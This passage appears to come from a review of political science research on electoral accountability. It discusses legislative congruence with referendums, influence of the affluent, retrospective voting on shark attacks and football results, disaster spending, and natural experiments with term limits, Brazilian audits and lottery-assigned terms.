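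Many studies measure only responsiveness, which poorly predicts congruence, or how often policy matches majority opinion. Matsusaka calculated both for 33 state laws, separately for each chamber of the legislature. Differences in responsiveness explained less than 1 percent of the variation in congruence.

### Referendums as a test of legislators

Those 33 laws had all gone to a referendum. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. The results show what voters in each district thought of that exact law after a campaign about it, whereas pollsters usually ask about the general idea. The drawbacks are that few laws go to a referendum, not everyone votes, and the campaign may have changed opinions since the legislature acted.

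Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten states with the referendum results in their own districts. The legislators voted with the majority of their district 66 percent of the time. The rate was 80 percent for laws that voters upheld and 49 percent for laws they repealed. The overall rate is probably lower than it would be for laws in general, because people challenge laws they dislike.

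Legislators mostly followed their own ideology, which Matsusaka measured with scores that place each legislator on a line from progressive to conservative. When a legislator's ideology agreed with the district's view of a law, the legislator voted with the district 93 percent of the time. When it did not, the figure was 28 percent. District opinion still made a difference, as his estimates of the chance that a legislator votes for a law show:

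| Support for the law in the district | Legislator's ideology is against the law | Legislator's ideology favours the law |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 78% |
| 60% | 50% | 94% |

About 88 percent of these legislators were on the same side, progressive or conservative, as their district's majority in the previous presidential election. Most mismatches arose when a district departed from its usual side on one issue and its legislator did not. For example, a Republican district might support a higher minimum wage while its legislator opposes it. Bundling can be expected to produce such mismatches, since voters who choose a conservative get conservative positions on every issue.

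Fear of losing the next election seemed to have little effect on how legislators voted. Those who had won narrowly were hardly more likely to vote with their districts than those who had won by 40 points. Legislators voted with their districts 17 percentage points more often when there was front-page newspaper coverage, but the difference shrank to about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when Matsusaka compared votes by the same legislator. Mistakes about what voters want do not explain much either, because legislators voted against their districts even when opinion there was very one-sided. In 2000 Alaska's legislature allowed hunters to use aircraft to kill wolves, less than four years after voters had banned the practice. Voters repealed the new law, with majorities against it in 29 of the 40 House districts.

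Matsusaka concludes that elections work mainly by selection, as Fearon and Mansbridge argued, so competitive elections may not improve representation. Legislators from districts decided by less than 10 points voted with the majority 60 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the rest, perhaps because a one-sided district is more likely to elect somebody who agrees with it.

Matsusaka's evidence against sanctioning is weaker than his evidence for selection. The ideology scores come from legislators' voting records, so they may partly reflect pressure from voters. Comparing safe seats with competitive ones cannot detect a threat that legislators in both face, and a legislator in a safe seat may still fear a challenger from her own party. Matsusaka also notes other research in which the prospect of re-election affects how hard legislators work, for example how often they attend.

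### Do citizens' initiatives bring policy closer to the majority?

In Matsusaka's study of ten issues, policy matched majority opinion 64 percent of the time in states that allow initiatives and 54 percent of the time elsewhere. The gap grew to 18 or 19 percentage points once he controlled for the size of the majority, education, region and some other differences between states.

It is hard to be sure that initiatives caused this. Eighteen of the 24 initiative states adopted initiatives before 1920, so the policies in the study cannot have led them to do so. But some older difference between states could have led to both initiatives and governments that follow the majority. For example, most initiative states are in the West, although adjusting for this made little difference to the result.

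Lax and Phillips found no such benefit from initiatives. Matsusaka suspects this is partly because they controlled for term limits. Most states with term limits adopted them by initiative, so controlling for them may hide part of the effect of initiatives. When he added the same control to his own analysis, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter.

Of his ten issues, term limits had the lowest match between policy and opinion, at 32 percent. Most voters wanted term limits and legislators had an obvious reason to oppose them, so it makes sense that initiatives helped most here. Without this issue, the estimated effect of initiatives remains but is smaller and less certain. The type of initiative may matter too, since legislatures can often rewrite an ordinary law after voters pass it. In the few states where citizens can propose ordinary laws but not constitutional amendments, congruence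 was 55 percent, about the same as in states with no initiatives.

Policy was also 11 to 13 points more likely to match majority opinion in states where judges face re-election, though this estimate is less certain. Whether this is a reason to elect judges depends on whether the majority was right and how the policies affected the minority.

### Congress as a whole

A legislature can ignore the majority even if most of its members vote as their districts want, because leaders decide which bills come to a vote and two chambers may have to agree. Starting in 2006, the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, asked Americans about specific bills before Congress. On 103 important bills up to 2022, Congress did what the majority wanted 55 percent of the time, by passing a popular bill or failing to pass an unpopular one. A majority supported 71 percent of the bills, so passing all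 103 would have matched majority opinion more often.

Most of the failures happened in the Senate. Of 69 popular bills that needed the approval of both chambers, the House passed 60 and the Senate 37. Giving small states as many senators as large ones accounts for little of this difference, because bills that were popular nationally were nearly always popular in most states too. The Senate's rules matter more, since they let a minority of senators block most bills. The Senate never voted on 22 of the bills that the House passed, and 19 of these were popular. Voters who wanted one of those bills had no Senate vote on it by which to judge their senators.

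The same obstacles stop unpopular bills, and about four in five bills that passed both chambers had majority support. Most of the exceptions are hard to classify as either failures or good judgement. Congress followed majority opinion on only about 30 percent of foreign policy issues, where its members may know things that the public does not. In 2008 it approved an unpopular rescue of Wall Street to prevent a financial collapse. A delegate would have voted against the rescue, while a trustee who believed it would work would have voted for it. Opinion data can show that Congress went against the majority, but judging whether it was right also requires working out what would have happened without the rescue.

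### Does policy follow the affluent?

These studies count everyone's opinion equally, but politicians may not. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002, using estimates of each one's support at different income levels. When they included both middle-income and affluent citizens' support in the same analysis, only the views of the affluent seemed to affect which proposals became policy. They concluded that "average citizens have little or no independent influence".

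Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, says that ordinary people still often get what they want, because the affluent tend to want the same things. In his view, ordinary people benefit from these decisions without causing them. He was replying to Peter Enns, whose *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argues that even when the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed middle-income people.

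In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often each income group got its way. Majorities of middle-income and affluent citizens agreed on 89.6 percent of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. These figures understate the gap between the groups, because most proposals fail and the middle more often opposed the change. The gap is clearer in adoption rates. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that only the affluent majority supported, and 26 percent of those that only the middle-income majority supported. Some of the affluent's wins moved policy to the left, as when the government allowed an abortion pill that most middle-income people opposed.

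A newer criticism concerns the practice of studying only proposals on which income groups differ. Enns, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes when they are combined. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Proposal | Support among poorer citizens | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
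|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Affluent citizens support proposals A and B more than poorer citizens do, and the reverse is true of C and D. Within each pair, the proposal with more support among poorer citizens is more likely to be adopted. But across all four proposals, support among poorer citizens is unrelated to the chance of adoption, so an analyst who combined the pairs would conclude that the government ignores them.

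However, the example does not prove that the government listens to poorer citizens. The table would be exactly the same if the government considered only affluent citizens' views and a policy's chance of adoption were 5 percentage points plus half the percentage of affluent citizens who supported it. Enns reports separate evidence that policy responds to the public as a whole.

The statistician Andrew Gelman questions how much this changes the political conclusion. In a blog exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”* (2026), he points out that proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns doubts that this pattern reflects the influence of the affluent, because it holds even for proposals that most of them oppose. They agree that the surveys reveal little about the very rich, since "affluent" here means roughly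 the top 10 or 20 percent.

Research on other countries has not settled whether policy favors the rich. Persson and Sundell (2024), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compare opinion and policy on about 3,000 issues in several countries and find that policy matches the opinions of the rich slightly more often. Elkjær and Iversen, in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, find that the middle class has kept its power over taxes and spending even as inequality has risen.

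## Election returns and laboratory tests of whether voters reward performance or luck

In the models, noise comes mostly from circumstances such as heavy rain and old pumps. Voters can add more noise by blaming or thanking incumbents for things no politician caused. Both kinds of noise matter in the same way to a mayor deciding how hard to work, because both make keeping her job depend less on her work.

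### Shark attacks in New Jersey

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast, and about three quarters of resort rooms were empty at the height of the season. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, defend their earlier finding that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about 3 percentage points in the four counties that depended on beach tourism when he stood for re-election that November. They compared these counties with 16 others, allowing for Wilson's 1912 vote and for places where local party machines had turned against him. They call such voting "blind retrospection" because people punish the incumbent for their losses without considering who caused them.

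Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the claim on all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, and repeated the New Jersey analysis comparing different sets of counties.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on the incumbent party's vote | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Four beach counties in 1916, as in the original study | −3.2 points | Yes |
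| Only the two counties where the attacks happened | −2.8 points | No |
| All coastal counties in New Jersey | −2.1 points | No |
| Four beach counties, with no allowance for party machines | −2.3 points | No |
| All 97 attacks, in the counties where they happened | −0.5 points | No |

Results for individual towns were even less stable. In Ocean County, Achen and Bartels had found that beach towns turned against Wilson by 12.8 points more than towns just inland did. The difference fell to 5.6 points when Fowler and Hall added one beach town that the original study had left out, and it disappeared across all four beach counties.

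Achen and Bartels reply that many of these alternatives ignore history. One of the "coastal" counties consisted largely of docks and warehouses, and they say that Fowler and Hall misunderstood how the beach towns ran elections at the time. When they tried several other ways to account for immigrant and urban voters, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. They also never claimed that shark attacks in general change votes. The 1916 attacks ruined a tourist season and people blamed the president, and Achen and Bartels doubt that this happened in many of the other 96 cases.

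That is a fair answer to the study of all 97 attacks, but Achen and Bartels have a weaker answer to another of Fowler and Hall's tests. Fowler and Hall compared coastal with inland counties in 593 state-level presidential election results with no recent fatal shark attack. They found a gap as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of these results and a statistically significant gap in 27 percent, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent. Achen and Bartels respond that coastal counties often differ politically from inland ones, and that this does not prove the sharks had no effect. But if such gaps are common without sharks, a single gap is weak evidence that sharks caused it. Someone who gave the shark theory a 10 percent chance beforehand, and was sure it would produce a gap this large if true, should raise that to only about 26 percent based on the size of the gap alone.

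Achen and Bartels regard the shark attacks as one example of a wider pattern. They argue that what matters is how many elections are influenced by at least one irrelevant event. They also studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and found that voters punished the president's party for them most of the time. But governments can prepare for droughts and help the victims, so droughts are not wholly irrelevant to their performance.

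### Football results

In *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo tested whether voters reward incumbents for college football wins, which politicians don't control. They matched the results of 62 teams with elections for president, senator and governor between 1964 and 2006. A win in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent's party an extra 1.6 percentage points of the vote in the team's home county. The effect was larger for teams with the biggest followings, and games played after the election had no effect. In case counties with strong teams simply liked incumbents more, they also used betting odds to separate surprising results from expected ones. They suggest that a win improves people's mood, which makes them think better of whoever is in office.

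Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes thought the design of the college football study was sound but suspected that its result was a fluke. As they explain in The Journal of Politics Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, journals would probably not have published a study that found no effect, so many published findings of this kind are due to chance. They could not rerun fifty years of games, so they tested four other predictions that should hold if the effect were real, and none did. The effect should have been stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and when the incumbent was personally seeking re-election. Professional football should also have affected votes.

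Healy's co-authors Malhotra and Mo then repeated the study with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, adding more recent elections. The estimated effects shrank but were mostly in the same direction, which the team took as broad support for the original claim. Fowler and Montagnes object that most of the enlarged dataset was old data, which would keep the estimates in the same direction even if the first result had been a fluke. In the new elections alone, most estimates are in the opposite direction. The two sides still disagree about which years count as new, but both accept that the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

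Ireland ought to be a good place to find an effect of sports results on votes. Its 4.9 million people buy about 1.5 million tickets a year for the national championships in Gaelic football and hurling, and the county teams mostly match electoral districts. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, compared match results with general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. Wins and losses had no systematic effect on votes for incumbents or governing parties. People surveyed just after their team's match also rated the prime minister no differently from those surveyed just before it.

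Money may influence voters more than sport does. In Spain's Christmas lottery, a winning number usually enriches many people in the same area at once. Manuel Bagues and Berta Esteve-Volart report in *Politicians' Luck of the Draw* (2016) that incumbents then receive significantly more votes in the winning provinces. So voters do seem to reward luck sometimes, but the football studies are poor evidence that they do so often. Even if the 1.6-point football effect were real, it would apply only in a team's home county and would rarely decide a statewide race.

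### When it makes sense to vote on a flood

A flood can show residents how their mayor handles an emergency, even though she didn't cause the rain. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that events outside an incumbent's control can therefore change how rational people vote.

Suppose a good mayor handles a flood well 80 percent of the time and a bad mayor does so 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that voters learn nothing about the mayor in a term without a flood, and that the challenger is 50 percent likely to be good. Voters elect whichever candidate is more likely to be good.

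| Chance that the mayor is good, before the flood season | Re-elected after a dry term | Re-elected after a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always | 60% of the time |
| 40% | Never | 50% of the time |

Floods make popular mayors more likely to lose re-election and give unpopular ones a chance to win it. The residents are choosing well. If the mayor starts with a 60 percent chance of being good, the chance of having a good mayor after the election is 68 percent with a flood and 60 percent without one. But because most incumbents start out ahead, a researcher who averaged over many towns would probably find that floods hurt incumbents, and might wrongly conclude that residents were blaming them for the rain.

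If voters are learning from disasters, they should react to what politicians do about them. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in *Make It Rain?* (2011) that American voters punish presidents and governors for weather damage, but respond much more strongly to what those officials do. When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, the president loses votes and the governor gains them.

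Evidence from India is more mixed. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (2012), by Shawn Cole, Andrew Healy and Eric Werker, found that governing coalitions in India lost 3.25 percentage points when rainfall was one standard deviation from its best level for farming, according to *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia. The Indian study also shows that voters punish a government less if it responds vigorously, as voters judging competence would. But they seem to consider rain and relief only from the year before the election, which is harder to defend.

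### Relief wins votes and prevention does not

Voters who reward politicians for responding well to a disaster can still create bad incentives if they ignore efforts to prevent it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They compared federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly direct payments to people, such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, training and emergency planning.

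They estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. If the estimate is right, each year's preparedness spending prevented about $2.9 billion of future damage, nearly as much as the government spent on relief.

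Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why preparedness spending wins no votes. A household that receives a relief payment knows exactly what it gained, while a stronger embankment benefits everyone a little. Nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without the embankment. The benefit may also arrive years later, when somebody else holds office. In their data, relief rose from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, although it rose to $3.55 if we include a new firefighter grant programme, which was mainly a response to terrorism.

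The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next dollar might achieve less. The estimated effect of relief on votes may also be too high. Healy and Malhotra cite research suggesting that politics, rather than need, drove nearly half of federal disaster payments. If presidents send relief to places where they expect to gain votes anyway, the payments will seem to win more votes than they do. Comparing each county with itself over time reduces this problem but does not remove it. The finding on preparedness is less open to this objection, since the same targeting should make preparedness spending look more popular than it is, and voters still did not appear to reward it.

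A mayor with a million euros may therefore do better politically by keeping the money to compensate flooded households than by preventing the flood, just as she may do better by repairing streets, which voters see, than by maintaining pumps, which they don't. Better information might change this. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in which people opposed preparedness spending because they didn't know about or misunderstood its advantages over relief, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

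### Why the last year counts most

Studies of American presidential elections have repeatedly found that economic growth in the election year affects the result far more than growth over the whole term. Suppose incomes rise by 3 percent a year in one president's first three years and not at all in the fourth. Under another president, they do not rise until the fourth year, when they grow by 3 percent. The first president leaves people about 9 percent better off and the second only 3 percent, but voters who consider just the final year will prefer the second.

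Voters may have a good reason to give the election year extra weight, such as thinking that a president's policies take time to work. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz tested other explanations with surveys and experiments in *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014). They found that people mean to judge the whole term but don't have a figure for growth over that period, so they unknowingly use recent conditions instead. When Healy and Lenz gave people the total growth over the term, the extra weight on the election year disappeared.

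Voters who judge a government mainly on recent results lose the less noisy average that a longer term could give them. They also give politicians a reason to time their policies. *The Political Business Cycle* (William Nordhaus, 1975) models a government whose voters remember recent unemployment and inflation best. In the model, the government creates jobs before the election and deals with the resulting inflation afterwards.

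Kenneth Rogoff showed in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) that such cycles can arise even without forgetful voters, if voters are rational but know less than the government about its competence. A competent government can afford more visible spending before an election, so voters can infer something about its ability from the spending. Rules against such spending might make voters worse off by hiding this information or by pushing politicians towards more wasteful ways of showing their competence.

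The evidence for cycles depends on the country. Cole and colleagues found that Indian governments gave more disaster relief in election years, as their voters' short memories would encourage. But Adi Brender and Allan Drazen, in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (2005), found that the tendency to run larger deficits before elections came almost entirely from countries that had recently become democracies. In later work they found no sign that such deficits help leaders win re-election, and in developed countries the deficits seemed to reduce the chance. Pre-election deficits may be less likely to win over voters who have experience of elections or better information about public budgets.

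### Elections in the laboratory

Election returns can't show how people ought to have voted, because nobody knows exactly how good each incumbent was. Researchers can design an experiment in which the choice has a right answer, as Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz did in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012). Each participant received a series of payments from an "allocator", and some allocators paid more on average than others. The participant then decided whether to keep the allocator or take a new one, knowing that this would affect future earnings. Early and recent payments were equally informative about an allocator's average, so participants should have weighted them equally. The researchers told them so and paid them according to their earnings.

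Participants still made mistakes like those in the studies of real elections. Those who learned about the coming vote only shortly before it gave too much weight to recent payments, compared with those who had known for longer. In a separate experiment, gains and losses from a lottery unrelated to the allocator influenced whether participants kept the allocator. In another, wording that drew attention to recent payments led participants to give them more weight, much as a campaign slogan might.

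The effect of advance notice suggests that part of the problem is a failure to keep track of early results. People have little reason to track them if they do not know they will have to judge someone. Real voters know when the next election is, but they may not start paying attention until the campaign.

In *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (2012), Jonathan Woon tested whether people punish politicians when doing so has no benefit for them. In his laboratory election, voters who looked ahead would try to pick the better type of politician. Many participants instead rewarded good results and punished bad ones, partly because this was easier than working out the incumbent's type and partly, it seems, because they wanted to hold the incumbent to account. This may answer Acemoglu's doubt about whether voters would carry out a threat that brings them no future benefit. If people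 like to punish bad results, politicians have reason to take the threat seriously.

Laboratory studies can establish that people make a particular mistake, but not how much it matters on election day. Participants decide alone, for small sums, without parties or newspapers to guide them. Election returns come from real campaigns, but they provide few independent cases, and researchers must make many choices about how to compare them. The two kinds of evidence agree most on the weight people give to recent results and less on luck. The laboratory lottery and the Spanish lottery both suggest that a windfall helps the incumbent, but the evidence on shark attacks and football results is too weak to show that unrelated misfortunes regularly change elections.

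### Why better voters may not get better government

In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014), Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that voters would not necessarily be better off without these mistakes. They use a series of models to show that when voters become better informed or more rational, politicians change their behaviour too, which can leave voters better or worse off.

Voters' forgetting might help in the earlier example, where the mayor's record makes her 80 percent likely to be good, against 50 percent for the challenger. Suppose that a bad mayor can raise her average result from 0 to a good mayor's 1 through extra work, but finds the work worthwhile only if it raises her chance of re-election by more than 25 percentage points. With rational voters, who remember her record, it would raise her chance by only 16 points, so she doesn't do it. Forgetful voters ignore her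 earlier record and demand a result of at least 0.5. With them, the same work raises her chance by 38 points, so she does it.

| | Rational voters | Forgetful voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average result this term | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average result next term, if nobody then faces re-election | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Total | 1.61 | 1.71 |

Forgetful voters dismiss more good mayors, but they are better off overall because they get more work out of bad ones. If the sacrifice were 50 percent of the value of another term, bad mayors would not work whether or not voters forgot. Forgetting would then have no benefit and would reduce the share of good mayors after the election from 81 to 75 percent.

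Voting based on football results could have similarly mixed effects. It would make voters worse at selecting good politicians and weaken the incentive to work in a close race, but it might make a safe incumbent less complacent. To show that elections control politicians badly, one therefore has to look at how politicians respond as well as at voters' mistakes. Healy and Malhotra did so for disasters and found that government spending followed the votes. It moved heavily towards relief, although they estimated that prevention was worth many times what it cost.

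## Term limits, term lengths and audits as natural experiments on politicians

Term limits offer a direct test of Barro's prediction that politicians behave worse in their last term, because the limits stop some politicians but not others from running again. Economists call this a natural experiment because a law or a lottery puts people in different conditions, roughly as a researcher would.

### Why the simplest comparison misleads

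Where mayors are limited to two terms, a researcher can compare those in their second term, who cannot run again, with those in their first. But second-term mayors have also all won re-election, so voters have already removed some of the worst, and they have had four years to learn the job. If losing the incentive to seek re-election makes them worse while selection and experience make them better, the effects may cancel out, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that elections don't affect how mayors behave. Experience may instead make corruption worse, since mayors can also learn how to steal.

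*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared American governors who could run again with those who could not, using data from 1950 to 1986. Among Democratic governors, taxes and spending were higher under those who had reached their term limit. Besley and Case also found that state income was lower in those years. But when they added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect on taxes and spending had faded over time, and they could not say why.

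*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) proposed an answer. More than half of the term-limited governors in the original data could serve only one term, so voters had never judged their work as governor. Most of these states later allowed two terms, and eventually only Virginia kept the one-term rule. After these changes, most term-limited governors had already won re-election.

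| Governor | Can run again? | Has won re-election? |
|---|---|---|
| First term, one-term limit | No | No |
| First term, two-term limit | Yes | No |
| Second term, two-term limit | No | Yes |
| Second term, no limit | Yes | Yes |

First-term governors with a one-term limit and those with a two-term limit differ only in whether they can run again, so comparing them measures discipline. Comparing governors in their only permitted term with governors in their second and last term measures what Alt and colleagues call competence. Neither group can run again, but the second has won re-election and gained experience. The data can't separate the effect of selection from that of experience, because every governor with a previous term of experience has also won re-election.

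### How large the two effects are

Alt and colleagues applied these comparisons to 14 states that moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit between 1950 and 2000. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's trend, economy and party politics. The table gives their estimates relative to governors limited to one term.

| | Discipline (first term, can run again) | Competence (second term, cannot run again) |
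|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, but possibly chance |

The two effects are about the same size, which would explain why the earlier finding faded. When most term-limited governors were in their only term, they spent about 5 percent more than newcomers who could run again. Once most were in a second term, the difference was less than 1 percent (4.8 minus 4.1), even if discipline and competence mattered as much as before.

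A state might have changed its law to keep an unusually good governor, which would exaggerate the benefit of being able to run again. Alt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without governors in office when the rules changed. The estimates for taxes barely changed and the others grew. They also compared states with a two-term limit to states with none, where the evidence for discipline is more mixed. Under second-term governors who could not run again, taxes were about 3 percent higher and states paid 0.12 points more interest than under those who could, but the differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

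The best evidence on governors therefore comes from a group of mostly Southern states in the last century. It will be hard to update because one-term limits have almost disappeared. Aruoba and colleagues' estimates for governors use more recent data but depend more on a model.

The balance between selection and incentives also seems to vary between offices. Alt and colleagues cite research finding that higher pay improved Italian mayors' performance mostly by bringing more competent people into office. Research on American judges found that those who could face a partisan opponent sentenced more harshly than those who faced only a vote on whether to keep them, and that most of the difference came from incentives.

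In legislatures that allow three or more terms, researchers can make a cleaner comparison by following the same member from a term when re-election is possible into a final term when it is not. The member's type stays the same, so a change in behaviour is more likely to come from the lost electoral incentive. In American state legislatures, members sponsor fewer bills and miss more votes once they cannot run again.

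### Lower taxes and better government

Alt and colleagues count low spending as good performance because research has found that voters punish governors who tax and spend more. But a governor can also save money by letting embankments decay, and voters might not object, since Healy and Malhotra found that they did not reward spending on disaster preparedness. Economic growth is closer to something voters want for its own sake, though a governor has limited influence over it.

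The prospect of re-election can also lead politicians to serve a small group of voters instead of the majority. List and Sturm (2006) used term limits to study this in environmental policy. In their model, most voters ignore environmental policy when choosing a governor, but a small group cares about it intensely. Governors who privately oppose that group's policy sometimes adopt it to win the group's votes. In practice, environmental spending changed when governors could no longer run for re-election, which supports Besley and Coate's concern about single-issue voters.

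Evidence that elections discipline politicians does not settle whether term limits are a bad idea. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that limits can still benefit voters. A limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their real preferences, and voters learn more about whom to keep. But Anthony Fowler points out in a 2024 primer for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government that limits remove high-quality officials. The competence estimates support him, because under a one-term limit voters cannot act on what they learn about an official in the first term.

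### Auditing Brazilian mayors

Theft is a better measure of bad government than spending is. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how it had spent federal money since 2001. They found that Itapetinga had advertised contracts for school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

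Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited money involved in rigged contracts, diverted funds or inflated invoices. Mayors could serve only two terms in a row. The corrupt share was 5.5 percent under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors, a difference they reported as 27 percent less corruption in the first term. The gap grew to 2.7 percentage points, or about 150,000 reais per town, when they compared similar towns audited at the same time in the same state. Mayors could return after sitting out a term, but only 12 percent of these second-term mayors won the office back in 2008, so most were effectively in their last term.

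This simple comparison of first and second terms has several problems, which Ferraz and Finan tried to address one at a time. One is that corrupt towns may be more likely to re-elect their mayors. To account for this, they compared towns where the incumbent had barely won a second term in 2000 with towns where the incumbent had barely lost to a newcomer. Luck decides many close races, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points depending on the method, but the estimates were imprecise and the smallest could easily be due to chance.

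Even when close races make the towns comparable, second-term mayors might be more skilled politicians than first-term mayors, and skilled politicians might be better at stealing. But the gap in corruption remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. It also remained when they used first-term mayors who had already served as mayor or local legislator, which suggests that practice at corruption was not the whole explanation. This second check is weaker because a local legislator has much less control over contracts than a mayor, and Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot rule out an effect of learning.

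They also counted failures that voters rarely notice, such as badly stored medicine. Elections should do little to prevent these, and the data fit that prediction. The result supports the idea that elections were restraining theft, but it also suggests that residents were still exposed to the other failures.

### What local media change

The lottery sent auditors to some towns before the municipal elections of 2004 and to others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) used this timing to compare mayors with the same level of reported corruption whose voters differed only in whether they had been told about it. J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil* gives the sample as 373 municipalities. Publishing the reports before the election reduced corrupt mayors' chances of re-election by about a fifth, and by more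 in places with a local radio station. A clean audit improved a mayor's chances where radio could spread the news. Voters evidently expected some corruption and adjusted their opinion in both directions. Researchers have since delivered audit results directly to voters in field experiments.

The earlier comparison of first and second terms seems to conflict with this. The prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points in towns without local media but made little difference in towns with local media. If radio helps voters punish corruption, one might expect first-term mayors to be especially careful in towns with a station.

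Both findings can be right, because exposure can hurt even a mayor who is not running again. She may fear prosecution or disgrace, and the gap between first and second terms was also small in towns with a public prosecutor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mayors in a town without a radio station steal 3 percent of public funds in a first term and 12 percent in a last term, while mayors in a town with a station steal 3 percent and 4 percent. The prospect of re-election then reduces theft by 9 points in the first town and 1 point in the second, although the second is better governed. The gap measures what elections add to the other restraints on a mayor, so a small gap may mean that those restraints are working.

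James Snyder and David Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) compares members of the US Congress who receive different amounts of local press coverage. It relies on how well newspaper markets fit the boundaries of congressional districts. Editors have good reason to report on a representative if nearly all their readers live in that representative's district, but less reason if their readers are spread over five districts, since each representative then interests only a few of them. How well a market fits a district has little to do with how hard the representative works, so this approach avoids the problem that hard-working politicians may attract more coverage.

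Where the fit was poor, papers wrote less about the representative and voters were less likely to know who it was. These representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more consistently, and their districts received less federal money. This is stronger evidence that coverage changes behaviour than Matsusaka's findings on front-page stories. But taxpayers in all districts fund the federal money that goes to one, so well-informed voters in every district might lead to more local projects than the country as a whole wants. The data also come from a time when most places still had a strong local newspaper.

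### Terms drawn by lot

If the threat of an election improves politicians' behaviour, more frequent elections might improve it further. Barro's model implies that short terms work better, but the model with noisy results implies the opposite. Legislatures have occasionally assigned term lengths by lottery, which allows an unusually clean test.

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once. The constitution required half of the seats to come up for election every two years, so a lottery gave some members two-year terms and others four. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi compared the two groups' attendance, committee work, speeches and bills, and found that members with four-year terms did more. They found the same pattern in the Senate, where a lottery in 2001 assigned terms of two, four or six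 years.

The researchers considered whether members with short terms were simply busy campaigning, but favoured the explanation that legislative work is partly an investment. A member who spends a year learning about flood insurance and building support for a bill may not benefit until the third year, so a member with a two-year term has less reason to start. Noise in voters' judgements could produce the same pattern, but the result does not show that noise is the cause, as the model with noisy results holds.

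Argentina was also a poor place to find strong electoral discipline. Most legislators did not return for another term, and party leaders had more say than voters over who got on the ballot, so the threat of being voted out was very weak and shorter terms could do little to strengthen it.

American state senators are more likely to seek re-election, and some of them also draw lots for the length of their terms. In Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, all senate seats come up for election after the boundaries change, and a lottery then decides which senators serve two years and which serve four. Rocío Titiunik's *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (2016) found that senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills. They did not seem more responsive to their constituents, although results differed somewhat between the states. They also raised and spent more money on campaigns.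 A six-month campaign takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only an eighth of a four-year one.

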